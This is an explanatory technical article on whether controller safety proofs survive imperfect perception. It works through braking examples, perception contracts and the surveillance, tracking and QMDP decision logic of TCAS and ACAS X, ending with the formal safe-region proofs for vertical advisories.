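# Whether safety proofs for controllers carry over from state inputs to raw perception

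## What a controller proof says, and what it assumes about sensing

A controller is the part of a machine that turns information about the current situation into commands, such as brake, turn left or climb. A safety proof for a controller is a mathematical argument that the machine, under those commands, never enters a situation its designers have declared unsafe, such as a collision or a departure from the lane. The proof covers every run that the mathematical model allows, while testing covers only the runs that somebody tried. Researchers have produced such proofs for ground robots, cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance.

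Most of this work assumes that the controller receives a few accurate numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle or the bearing of another aircraft. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) cites a dozen works with safety proofs for systems whose sensors deliver only a few numbers, all in the absence of sensor noise. Real machines have to work out such numbers from radar echoes, laser scans, radio messages or camera images, and some newer controllers skip this step and map the image directly to a command.

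A controller's safety proof carries over to the real machine only with a further premise about perception. That premise needs its own support, because the original proof provides no evidence for it.

### The theorem and the missing premise

The notation here follows *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026). The *state* $x$ is the list of true physical quantities that matter for safety. For a car keeping its lane behind another car, the state consists of the positions, headings and speeds of both cars, the gap between them and the distance to the lane centre. The *dynamics* $f$ give the next state, $f(x, u)$, from the current state and a command $u$. The *observation* $y$ is what the controller receives, and the *controller* $g$ turns it into the command, $u = g(y)$.

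Between the world and that observation stands the *perception map* $h(x, e)$: the sensor, the signal processing and any neural network that interprets the signal, all treated as one function. Its second argument, $e$, is the environment, meaning light, fog, rain and whatever else changes the signal without changing the state. Put together:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, g(h(x_t, e)))$$

Engineers call this a closed loop, because each command alters the next state and, through it, the next observation.

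Now write $h^*$ for perfect perception, a function that copies the needed quantities out of $x$ and does not depend on $e$ at all. The usual theorem concerns a set $R$ of safe states:

$$\text{if } x \in R, \text{ then } f(x,\, g(h^*(x))) \in R$$

A machine that starts in $R$ is still in $R$ after one step, hence after two, and so on without limit. Such an $R$ is an *invariant set*, and it is how a statement about a single step becomes a guarantee for a trip of any length. The claim that people want in practice looks almost the same:

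$$\text{for every } x \in R \text{ and every } e \in E', \quad f(x,\, g(h(x, e))) \in R$$

Here $E'$ is the stated range of environments in which the system has to work, its *operational design domain*.

For each state $x$, the set of harmless observations is $Y(x) = \{y : f(x, g(y)) \in R\}$. The theorem amounts to $h^*(x) \in Y(x)$, meaning that the true observation is harmless. The practical claim amounts to $h(x, e) \in Y(x)$ for every $x$ in $R$ and every $e$ in $E'$, and this is the missing premise. It is weaker than requiring accurate perception, because it allows any error the controller can tolerate in that state. A rule that specifies, for each state, which observations perception may return without endangering safety is called a *perception contract*. The theorem gives no information about $h$ or about how far $Y(x)$ extends around the true observation, so $Y(x)$ could contain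 only that observation.

The easiest way to close the gap is to set $h = h^*$. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) explains that in the state-based setting, the controller observes the state exactly and the environment plays no role. With a camera, the observation also depends on lighting and weather, and the function from state to image has no closed-form description, so a proof cannot simply include $h$ alongside $f$ and $g$.

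Miao and colleagues state that the theorem with $h^*$ gives no guarantee when a real neural network replaces $h^*$. They tested the effect of using real networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 54 cruise-control scenarios that combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 ended safely when the simulator supplied the true gap and lane position. When two neural networks supplied them from camera images (YOLO for the car ahead, LaneNet for the lane), nine ended safely and the other 45 ended in a collision or outside the lane.

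The comparison is useful because the controllers, the roads and the vehicle physics stayed the same throughout, so the failures come from perception. It doesn't estimate how often such cars would fail on a road, because all nine successes came in clear weather and Miao and colleagues chose the other five weather settings to be extreme. The 54 safe runs also don't prove the theorem for $h^*$.

### Braking for an obstacle

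A vehicle drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs $v^2/(2b) = 400/10 = 40$ m to stop. The controller reads the distance every 0.1 s, during which the vehicle covers 2 m. The controller brakes at the first reading of 42 m or less and keeps braking until the vehicle stops.

This is safe when the readings are true. If a reading is above 42 m, more than 40 m will remain at the next reading, which is still enough to stop. The invariant set is the set of states where the distance to the obstacle exceeds the stopping distance from the current speed.

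Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a general version of this with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix digital decisions with continuous motion. Their robot may also accelerate, at up to $A$, and makes a decision at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. It may pick a new course only if the distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

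$$\left(v\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}A\varepsilon^2\right) + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}$$

The bracket is the distance the robot covers at full acceleration before its next decision, and the fraction is the stopping distance from the speed it reached by then. With $A = 0$ the sum is 2 + 40 = 42 m, as above.

Suppose that readings can be 3 m too long. At a true distance of just over 39 m, the controller may receive a reading of just over 42 m, so the vehicle does not brake. A tenth of a second later it has just over 37 m left but needs 40 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{400 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 37} = \sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5 m/s, which is roughly 20 km/h. The collision happens because the observation fell outside $Y(x)$. The original proof contains no mistake, and the brakes and the rule are unchanged.

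A threshold of 45 m restores the proof, because any reading above 45 m implies a true distance above 42 m. Mitsch and colleagues also proved that if the measured position can be off by at most $\Delta_p$, adding $\Delta_p$ to the safe distance is enough. (Their theorem allows for moving obstacles, and setting the obstacle's speed to zero gives the 45 m threshold.) They treat errors in the measured speed separately. These errors raise the threshold more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the speedometer shows 20 m/s but the true speed may be 21 m/s, the threshold rises from 42 m to 46.2 m even with perfect distance readings.

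The example also shows that whether a sensor error matters depends on its direction and on the distance to the obstacle. Readings that are too short only make the vehicle brake early, which is a nuisance but not dangerous here. A reading that is 30 m too long does no harm when the obstacle is 200 m away. The 45 m rule requires only that the reading be 45 m or less whenever the true distance is 42 m or less.

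The repaired safety argument depends on one number about the sensor, the 3 m bound. The theorem cannot help with choosing that number, because it holds for any $\Delta_p$. Mitsch and colleagues suggest taking the bound from the sensor's specification or from experimental measurements, and they add that if the bound holds only with some probability, the proof gives a probability of safety instead of a guarantee. More generally, they write that verification can show that a model has no bugs but cannot show whether the model is realistic.

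Some errors have no such number. If the detector misses the obstacle, the controller receives no distance, which the braking rule treats as an infinite one, so no threshold is large enough. This is a realistic case. In one of the rain-and-fog scenes that Miao and colleagues show, the network fails to detect a vehicle. Mitsch and colleagues do have a theorem for robots with a limited field of view. Under it, the robot must be able to stop inside the area its sensors cover, and collisions with obstacles it could not see don't count as its fault. That seems reasonable for something that comes from behind, but it doesn't help with a parked lorry straight ahead that the software missed.

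### Estimated inputs, or a new controller

In the cases so far, the verified controller is unchanged and only its inputs are different. This is true of the cruise controllers above and of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for large unmanned aircraft that uses the range, bearing, heading and speed of the other aircraft. The old theorem is still about the right function, $g$, and only a claim about $h$ is missing. One can state that claim in metres and degrees and check it against the true values on an instrumented test track.

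*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) handles this case by combining the controller, the observation function and the state estimator into one closed loop whose only external input is the perceptual uncertainty. The analyst can then apply methods for computing the worst-case effect of a disturbance, but still has to supply the size of the uncertainty.

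The old theorem about $g$, a function of a few numbers, does not cover a new controller that acts on raw data, even if the engineers trained the new controller to imitate $g$. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write the loop as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, C(P(s_t)))$, where $s$ is the state, $P$ is the camera and $C$ is a neural network that maps an image directly to an action. This loop does not contain $g$. In their experiments, $C$ takes an image of 96 by 96 pixels, which is 9,216 numbers.

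The old tools also cannot be applied directly to $C$. Verisig, POLAR and ReachNN propagate sets of states, step by step, through a network and the vehicle dynamics. This requires an input of a few state variables, and no equation maps a physical state to a camera image.

The old proof still provides $R$ and, for each state in it, the set of commands that keep the machine inside. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, show how to reuse them. They begin with a *control envelope*, a proved rule that permits a range of commands where an ordinary controller would output one. For a car behind another car, the envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations when the gap and the relative speed make them safe. The guarantee still holds when a neural network replaces the envelope if one can prove that,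 for every state in the invariant set, the network's command is among those the envelope permits.

Their network still receives position and speed as true numbers. For a network that receives images, the corresponding condition would be that $C(P(x, e))$ is a permitted command at $x$, for every $x$ in $R$ and every $e$ in $E'$. This condition again depends on the camera and the weather. Replacing the controller therefore does not remove the need for the missing premise, and if anything makes it harder to check, because there is no longer an estimated distance to compare with a measured one.

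### One pass through the network, or the whole loop

Much of what is called neural network verification is *open-loop*. It proves that for every input in a given set, a single run of the network produces an output with a given property. *Closed-loop* verification analyzes the network and the vehicle interacting in a feedback loop, and checks whether the resulting motion stays safe over time.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, cite a typical open-loop property, that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. This property doesn't guarantee that the turn comes early enough, or that the network won't command something else a second later. In the closed loop, Bak and Tran found collisions even with perfect sensor information. It therefore makes sense to check that a proof covers the closed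 loop before asking whether it carries over to real sensors.

Closed-loop results cover different lengths of time. One common method, which ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, describe as time-bounded reachability, unrolls the loop and tracks every state the system can reach within a limited period. Teuber and colleagues object that such guarantees often cover only seconds, whereas a cruise control must be safe however long the trip lasts. An invariant set removes the time limit. It also makes open-loop checks useful, because once the envelope has been proved safe, only a property of a single pass through the network remains to be proved.

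The usual open-loop check of a perception network may not supply the missing premise, because it shows only that the output hardly moves when each pixel changes by a small amount. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) object that bounds on pixel changes fail to capture the structure of many real-world effects. For instance, a slight tilt of the camera can be described by a single number, yet it can change many pixels at once, some of them by a lot.

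A more basic problem than the choice of perturbation is that, as Mitra and colleagues point out, the safety specification is not an input-output property of the network. It relates the network's estimate to the true state, which the pixels do not contain. It is easy to require that a lane detector report the correct distance to the lane centre, but unrealistic to define lane markings by pixel colour. In the braking example, a verifier would first need a definition of the set of all images that show an obstacle 42 m ahead, in every permitted kind of light and rain. Without a model of how the camera produces those images, that set cannot be defined, and the evidence has to come from measurements of the sensor against the true state.

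## How aircraft obtain information about surrounding traffic

Aircraft collision avoidance is a useful case for studying the perception map $h$ because published specifications describe most of its steps. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, has flown on airliners since 1990. ACAS X is the family of systems designed to succeed it, with ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft. Both systems have a surveillance part that estimates where other aircraft are and how they are moving, and a decision part that uses these estimates to choose an *advisory*, such as a climb at 1,500 ft/min. The aircraft carrying the system is the *ownship*, and the aircraft it has to avoid is the *intruder*.

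### Transponder replies

Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when it receives an interrogation. Transponders were already widely used for air traffic control when engineers began work on TCAS, and a ground rule of the project was that existing transponders had to stay as they were (Harman, 1989, *TCAS*). TCAS therefore sends the same kind of interrogation as a ground radar, on 1030 MHz, and listens for the standard reply on 1090 MHz. It gets three quantities of very different quality from this exchange.

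Range is the most accurate of these measurements. The system measures the time from interrogation to reply, subtracts the transponder's known internal delay, and converts half of the remainder into a distance. A signal takes about 12 microseconds to travel one nautical mile and back, so a timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the measured range by only about 15 m.

Bearing measurements are much less accurate. TCAS estimates bearing with a four-element directional antenna (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). The reply reaches each element with a slightly different strength and phase, and TCAS works out the direction from those differences. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) calls this estimation difficult and adds that its errors are correlated in time, which makes averaging less effective. If each second's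 error were independent, averaging ten readings would cut the typical error to about a third of that of a single reading. An error that persists for ten seconds remains in the average, and the resulting track looks steady even though it is wrong.

A bearing error of 5 degrees, chosen here for illustration, would shift the measured position of an intruder 3 nautical miles away sideways by about 1,600 ft. ACAS X researchers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, so an error of 1,600 ft is easily enough to place an intruder on the wrong side. According to Kuchar and Drumm, TCAS issues only vertical advisories because the bearing is generally too inaccurate to tell whether a left or a right turn is appropriate.

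The ownship gets an intruder's altitude from the reply, which contains the reading of the intruder's own pressure altimeter in steps of 25 or 100 ft. These steps distort the vertical speed more than the altitude. An intruder climbing at 500 ft/min takes 12 seconds to pass through a 100 ft step. During that time its reported altitude stays constant, as in level flight, and then it jumps by 100 ft within one second, which taken literally is a climb of 6,000 ft/min. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) reports that the ACAS X developers changed the vertical tracker to account for the steps explicitly, and that this can improve performance a lot for intruders that report in 100 ft steps.

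According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS interrogates once every five seconds or once per second, depending on the threat level. Two jets approaching head-on at 250 m/s each get 500 m closer in one second and 2.5 km closer in five. More frequent interrogation would help, but ground radars need the same frequencies and transponders. Kuchar and Drumm describe a compromise in which nearby TCAS units together should take up no more than 2% of any transponder's time. Each unit therefore counts the others nearby and lowers its transmit power if there are many, which shortens the distance at which it can detect traffic. Power can be lowered only so far because TCAS needs some minimum range to be useful, and in very dense airspace TCAS can still take up more than 2% of a transponder's time.

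In the notation of the previous section, the environment $e$ therefore includes the number of other equipped aircraft nearby. Older transponders add to the problem because they have no individual address, so all aircraft in the area that carry them reply at once, and their replies can overlap and garble each other. A modern Mode S transponder has its own 24-bit address and answers only interrogations directed at it.

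TCAS does not protect against all traffic. It cannot detect aircraft without a working transponder, including some gliders and ultralights, so pilots have to spot and avoid these themselves. A few old transponders do not report altitude, and TCAS cannot issue avoidance commands against aircraft that carry them.

### Broadcast positions

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) works without interrogation. Each aircraft determines its own position by satellite navigation and periodically transmits it with its velocity and altitude. This removes the bearing problem, because the ownship can compute the direction to the intruder from the two aircraft's coordinates.

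A drawback of these broadcasts is that the receiving aircraft measures nothing itself. The position comes from the sender's satellite receiver, and the sender also supplies the codes that describe its accuracy and integrity. If interference disturbs that receiver, the message can be well formed but contain a wrong position. Interference at the ownship can also cause errors, because the system needs the ownship's satellite position to convert a broadcast into a relative position. Range from a reply time and bearing from an antenna do not depend on satellites, so comparing them with the broadcast can expose many errors that the broadcast alone would not reveal.

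This seems to be the main reason for the rule, reported by Katz and colleagues, that a collision avoidance system may use ADS-B data only after validating it by transponder interrogation. *SESAR 2020 TS IRS for ACAS Xa* (Jošth Adamová, Kubalčík and Boyero Pérez, 2019), a technical specification from the European air traffic management research programme SESAR, describes the procedure for ACAS Xa. The system stores a short history of paired estimates, one from interrogation and one from ADS-B, each pair referring to the same moment. It compares the two estimates in each pair by range, bearing and altitude, and checks the quality codes in the broadcast against required minimums. If either check fails, it uses the interrogation data.

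The comparison is weaker for altitude because both sources get their vertical information from the same place. The specification gives this as the reason ACAS Xa uses the same vertical tracker for both. A faulty altimeter on the intruder would put the same wrong altitude into the reply and the broadcast, so the two would agree. This is a problem because the system's advisories are all climbs and descents.

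TCAS makes much less use of ADS-B than ACAS Xa does. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that some modified TCAS units use ADS-B to help track traffic, which reduces interrogations, but that TCAS goes back to transponder surveillance alone well before it issues an advisory. ACAS Xa gives priority to ADS-B data that has passed the checks, but it issues its basic avoidance advisories only if interrogation of the intruder is working.

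### Radar and cameras

Only a sensor that needs no cooperation from other aircraft can detect one that has no transponder and broadcasts nothing. In crewed aircraft, pilots have traditionally watched for such traffic themselves. Unmanned aircraft have no pilot on board, so the ACAS X designers included support for air-to-air radar and for electro-optical and infrared cameras.

Radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. Engineers tried it in the first studies of airborne collision avoidance, before TCAS, but gave it up, partly because it could not estimate the intruder's altitude accurately. A camera measures angles well because each pixel corresponds to a direction, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Software has to infer the distance from the apparent size of the aircraft or from changes over several images.

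There is rarely any doubt that a transponder reply came from an aircraft, but with a camera or radar, software first has to decide whether a faint spot or echo is an aircraft, a bird, a cloud edge or nothing. It can therefore miss an aircraft entirely, like the missed obstacle in the braking example, where no margin in metres was large enough. Katz and colleagues call these sensors difficult to model and consider it important to assess how well they detect aircraft and to derive requirements for them. They cite work on choosing test cases efficiently, because testing every combination of conditions would take too long.

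ACAS Xa, as specified in 2019, accepts data only from interrogation and ADS-B. The other sensors are meant for other versions of ACAS X, especially those for unmanned aircraft.

### From measurements to one track per aircraft

ACAS X separates surveillance from decisions more strictly than TCAS does. A signal processing stage decodes the radio messages and measures range and bearing. A surveillance and tracking module turns these measurements into estimates, and a threat resolution module chooses the advisory. The interface between these two modules is standardized, so a new sensor should require changes only to the stages before the interface. Developers call this arrangement "plug and play."

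The tracking module keeps a separate *track* for each source, which is a running estimate of the intruder's position and velocity. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement from the current estimate, compares the prediction with the actual measurement, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The estimate moves further when the sensor's errors are assumed to be smaller. The filter also updates a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the estimate is and in which directions.

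The specification by Jošth Adamová and colleagues shows how much design goes into handling particular errors. Interrogation data passes through three filters. The first handles altitude. The second works in three dimensions and is designed to tolerate poor bearings. The system uses only the intruder's direction and sideways motion from this filter. The third estimates horizontal range and its rate of change, presumably to keep the good range measurements from mixing with the bad bearings. A separate test detects outliers by comparing a new measurement's distance from the prediction with the expected spread. If measurements stop arriving, the system extrapolates the track for a while and then deletes it.

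Kuchar and Drumm note that TCAS estimates can lag behind the real situation when an aircraft accelerates suddenly, because measurements come once per second and the filters smooth them. This lag can lead to an advisory that is too weak or even in the wrong direction. TCAS also withholds an advisory when its estimate of the intruder's track is very uncertain. In the 2013 version of ACAS X that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe, the system could not issue any advisory in the first three seconds of a track, so that the filters had time to settle. This wait matters little when a transponder has made the intruder detectable from far away, but it is a serious delay when a camera has only just detected it.

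The module then determines which tracks belong to the same aircraft. If both tracks include an aircraft address, it compares the addresses. Otherwise, it uses a measure of distance between the tracks. A mistake can make one intruder appear as two, or merge two aircraft into one. Such mistakes are hard to handle in a proof that relies on a position error bound such as $\Delta_p$, because the bound applies only when the estimate refers to the right aircraft.

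If several tracks describe the same intruder, ACAS Xa sends only the best one to the decision logic. The original concept of operations called for filters that combine the sources into a single best estimate, but Jošth Adamová and colleagues note that the implementation selects between sources instead. Selection wastes some information, and the estimate can jump when the system switches sources. But selection is simpler to analyze, because only one source's errors matter at any moment.

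ADS-B messages include an accuracy category for position. According to the specification, an updated version of ACAS Xa still checks this category against the required minimum, but its own calculations treat every broadcast as category 7, even if the sender declares something better. The stated purpose is to "inhibit over-self-confidence of ADS-B tracker". The designers therefore deliberately made the system more uncertain than its input data would justify. This can be safer because of how the decision logic uses uncertainty.

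### The belief state

TCAS passes a single best estimate of the intruder's state to its decision logic, whereas ACAS X passes a *belief state*, a set of possible states weighted by likelihood. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that these states lie close together when uncertainty is low and spread out when it is high.

ACAS Xa uses nine weighted samples to describe the intruder's horizontal position and velocity relative to the ownship, and five to describe its relative altitude and vertical speed. These counts match a standard method that places one sample at the mean and two more for each dimension, one on either side of the mean. The horizontal state has four dimensions ($2 \times 4 + 1 = 9$) and the vertical state has two ($2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$).

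The decision logic receives a report with these samples once per second. The samples and their weights amount to 60 numbers for each intruder, and the report also includes some flags and coordination data. The logic never receives raw sensor data such as reply times, phase differences between antenna elements or images, and the samples don't show whether a bearing error has persisted for the last ten seconds.

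The logic then compresses the horizontal samples further, into a single variable $\tau$, the time until horizontal separation is lost. The table for vertical advisories has only four other variables: the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the advisory currently in force. Either aircraft may turn, so $\tau$ is uncertain, and the system computes a probability for each whole number of seconds from 0 to 41.

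In the braking example, the observation was one number and the perception contract limited its error. In ACAS X, the observation $y$ is a set of weighted samples, so the contract would have to specify which sets are harmless for a given true state. A set centred slightly off the true state may be harmless if it is widely spread but harmful if it is tight.

### Choosing an advisory from weighted samples

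The ACAS X logic is a large table that stores, for each state on a grid and each available advisory, the total penalty expected to follow. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty, while disturbing the pilots with an alert or reversing an earlier advisory carries a small one. Engineers compute the table in advance by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. The version that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe has about 15 million grid points. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a near mid-air collision and 0.0025 to an alert, so 400 alerts carry the same total penalty as one near mid-air collision.

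The computation allows for uncertainty about the future, such as random accelerations of the intruder and slow reactions by the pilot. It treats the present state as known. Uncertainty about the present enters only in flight, through a method called QMDP. For a belief state with samples $s_i$ and weights $w_i$, the value of an advisory $a$ is

$$Q(b, a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q(s_i, a)$$

where $Q(s_i, a)$ comes from the table, by interpolation if $s_i$ lies between grid points. The system selects the advisory with the highest value. (Asmar and Kochenderfer work with costs and pick the lowest, which amounts to the same thing.) Before the final choice, ACAS X also applies some penalties that are not in the table, for instance to rule out a descent close to the ground.

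An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose the belief state has two samples, and the intruder will pass at a safe distance in sample A but is on a collision course in sample B.

| | Weight | Value of climbing | Value of no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| Sample B | 0.4 | −2 | −100 |
| Weighted value | | −1.4 | −40 |

A system that considered only the likelier sample would do nothing, because in that sample doing nothing scores 0 and climbing scores −1. Weighting both samples by probability strongly favours climbing. The climb is probably unnecessary, but the penalty for it is small, and doing nothing carries a 40% chance of disaster.

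With the same numbers, the system would climb whenever the dangerous sample, B, had a weight above about 1%. If sample B has weight $w$, no action is worth $-100w$ and climbing is worth $-(1 - w) - 2w = -1 - w$, so climbing is better when $w$ exceeds 1/99.

The decision can therefore depend on whether the tracker assigns an unlikely state 2% or 0.5%. An overconfident tracker gets these small probabilities wrong because it concentrates the samples around its best estimate and gives the dangerous case too little weight, or none. This is the reason for the precaution with ADS-B accuracy. If the tracker is too cautious, the result is usually some extra alerts, but if it is too confident, an alert can be missing. Holland and colleagues cite empirical studies in which taking state uncertainty into account made the system significantly more robust. These studies support the method when the weights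 are about right, but they don't establish that the weights are right when a sensor fails in a way its error model doesn't include.

### What QMDP leaves out

The values in the table assume that the system will know the exact state from the next second onwards. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for decisions under incomplete information, and an MDP is the simpler model in which the state is known. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey, explains that QMDP assumes all partial observability disappears after a single step. QMDP therefore gives an action no extra value for improving the information. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) likewise says that any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP is incidental, and it calls the resulting decisions inherently suboptimal.

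In another invented example, an intruder is equally likely to pass just above or just below the ownship. Climbing is worth −100 if the intruder is above and −1 if it is below, and descending is the reverse, so each has a weighted value of −50.5. Waiting one second is worth −2 in both cases, because the table is calculated as if the intruder's position will then be known and the system will choose correctly. QMDP therefore waits, which is the right choice if the next measurement shows whether the intruder will pass above or below. If the intruder reports altitude in 100 ft steps, the next several measurements may not show this, and the system keeps waiting until the table values for waiting also become bad. Suppose there is a fourth option, worth −2.1 in both cases, that is certain to reveal where the intruder is. It is the best choice if waiting would reveal nothing, but QMDP never takes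 it because the table gives waiting a higher value.

The method is also optimistic. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* notes that the QMDP value is an upper bound on the value that the best strategy could achieve with incomplete information. The expected cost in the table is therefore a lower bound on what the system will incur. It is fine to rank advisories by these costs, but they are not a guarantee about the risk of collision.

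Some methods avoid this simplification. *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, by Bai, Hsu and colleagues, builds several models of collision avoidance that include incomplete information from the start, and solves them directly with an algorithm called Monte Carlo Value Iteration. ACAS X kept QMDP, which needs very little computation in flight.

For an airliner that tracks transponders, the loss is probably modest. Climbing does little to improve the next reply, and a part of the system outside the decision logic sets the interrogation rate. With a camera, the loss could be larger, because turning the ownship changes what is in view and QMDP assigns no value to turning for a better look.

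### How the inputs fall short in service

Errors in transmitted data were a concern from the beginning. In the mid-1970s, researchers at Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that developed the surveillance part of TCAS, began monitoring aircraft around Boston for errors that would affect a collision avoidance system, such as garbled altitude reports.

Kochenderfer and colleagues later analyzed more than four years of TCAS advisories recorded in the United States. About half (51%) came from encounters where two aircraft were passing each other with an intentional vertical separation of 500 ft in visual conditions. Approaches to parallel runways accounted for 12%, and encounters with a controlled separation of 1,000 ft for another 6%. Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed the difficulty of these procedures to missing information about what pilots and controllers intend. An aircraft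 that is descending towards the ownship's altitude and is about to level off 1,000 ft above it has the same position and speed as one that will continue down. A better sensor of the same kind would not distinguish the two, and the state that TCAS estimates contains no variable for the difference.

Intentions also played a part in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. Both aircraft received TCAS advisories, but one crew followed a conflicting instruction from the air traffic controller, and TCAS did not reverse the other aircraft's advisory. Better range or bearing measurements would not have helped, because the failure lay in the assumption that pilots follow their advisories.

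Two aircraft in the same encounter can also estimate it differently, because each has its own sensors with their own errors. Both might then choose to climb. TCAS and ACAS X address this conflict, though not the underlying sensor errors, by coordinating over radio. An aircraft that selects a climb transmits a message instructing the other not to climb, and if the two choices conflict, the choice of the aircraft with the lower Mode S address prevails.

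### What aircraft have to carry

TCAS was still the mandatory system when Katz and colleagues wrote in October 2025. US rules require it on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 15,000 kg. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets lower thresholds, at more than 19 seats or 5,700 kg. Many business jets and helicopters carry it voluntarily.

ACAS X is an accepted international standard. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe published the requirements for ACAS Xa in September 2018, and developers then expected airlines to begin installing it between 2020 and 2023. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) projected more than 30,000 eventual installations. Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to stay in use well after ACAS X is introduced, so the two systems have to work together.

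ADS-B has separate functions for transmitting (ADS-B Out) and receiving (ADS-B In). The US mandate that took effect in 2020 covers ADS-B Out. It requires most aircraft in US airspace to have a high-integrity satellite receiver and broadcast their position. An aircraft that only transmits is visible to others but gets no traffic information from their broadcasts.

Most small private aircraft have no collision avoidance system. In some classes of airspace, the intruder an ACAS X aircraft is most likely to meet has only a transponder, so ACAS X will continue to base many advisories on reply times, antenna phases and rounded altitudes.

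## What has been proved about ACAS X and ACAS Xu

Formal analysis of ACAS X and ACAS Xu has concentrated on the decision logic. In flight this logic works from a belief state, but most of the proofs assume it receives a single exact state ($h = h^*$ in the earlier notation). The proofs differ a lot in whether they cover one run of a neural network or a whole encounter, and in whether they allow for an intruder that turns or climbs or assume it flies in a straight line.

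### Safe regions for vertical advisories

A group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked with the developers of ACAS X to analyse the airliner version during its development. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out that no such system can prevent every near mid-air collision, because no advisory helps if two aircraft are head-on at the same altitude and already too close. They therefore set out to find, for each advisory, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it is certain to stay clear of the intruder. These positions and speeds make up the advisory's *safe region*.

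The proofs assume that the ownship knows the relative position, speed and direction of both aircraft exactly. They also assume that both aircraft fly straight over the ground at constant speed and that the intruder keeps its vertical speed, so only the ownship's vertical speed changes. For most advisories, they assume that the pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least $g/4$. For advisories that strengthen an earlier one, they assume a response within 3 seconds and an acceleration of at least $g/3$. The pilot may always climb or descend harder than the advisory requires.

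Straight tracks simplify the geometry, because they allow every encounter to be redrawn as a head-on one in a single vertical plane. Suppose that the advisory is to climb at $v_{lo}$ or faster and that the ownship's vertical speed $v$ is still below that. The *nominal trajectory* is the weakest response that counts as compliance: the ownship accelerates upwards at exactly $a = g/4$ until it reaches $v_{lo}$ and then holds that rate. With an immediate reaction and a closing speed of $r_v$, the ownship's position after $t$ seconds is $r_n = r_v t$ horizontally and, vertically,

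$$h_n = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{while } t < (v_{lo} - v)/a \\[4pt] v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

A pilot who complies is always on this curve or above it. Around each point of the curve lies the collision volume, a flat cylinder with a radius of 500 ft that extends 100 ft up and down. An intruder that starts at horizontal distance $r$ and relative altitude $h$ is in the safe region if it is always either beside this cylinder or below it:

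$$\text{for every } t \ge 0: \quad |r - r_n| > 500 \ \text{ or } \ h_n - h > 100$$

There is no safe area above the cylinder's path, because the pilot is free to climb faster than the advisory asks.

For example, an ownship and an intruder are flying level at the same altitude when the ownship is told to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) or more. If the pilot reacts at once, the ownship needs about 5.6 seconds to get 100 ft higher. If two jets approach each other at 250 m/s each, a closing speed of 1,640 ft/s, the advisory is safe only if they are more than about 9,600 ft apart. During a delay, the pilot may still be manoeuvring in the wrong direction. If the ownship accelerates downward at $g/3$ for three seconds before starting to climb, it needs about 17 seconds, and the distance grows to about 28,500 ft. An altitude error of 50 ft would add another two seconds, or 3,300 ft, but the safe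 regions don't allow for this.

The proof uses *differential dynamic logic*, the language of the theorem prover KeYmaera. Its formulas have the form $p \rightarrow [\alpha]q$, which means that if $p$ holds at the start, $q$ holds after every possible run of the program $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is a loop. In each pass, the system either keeps its current advisory or issues a new one whose safe region contains the current state. The pilot then picks any acceleration that complies with it, and the aircraft move according to the differential equations. The theorem is that no near mid-air collision occurs, however often the loop repeats. The safe region plays the same role as the invariant set $R$ in the braking example, except that it depends on the advisory in force.

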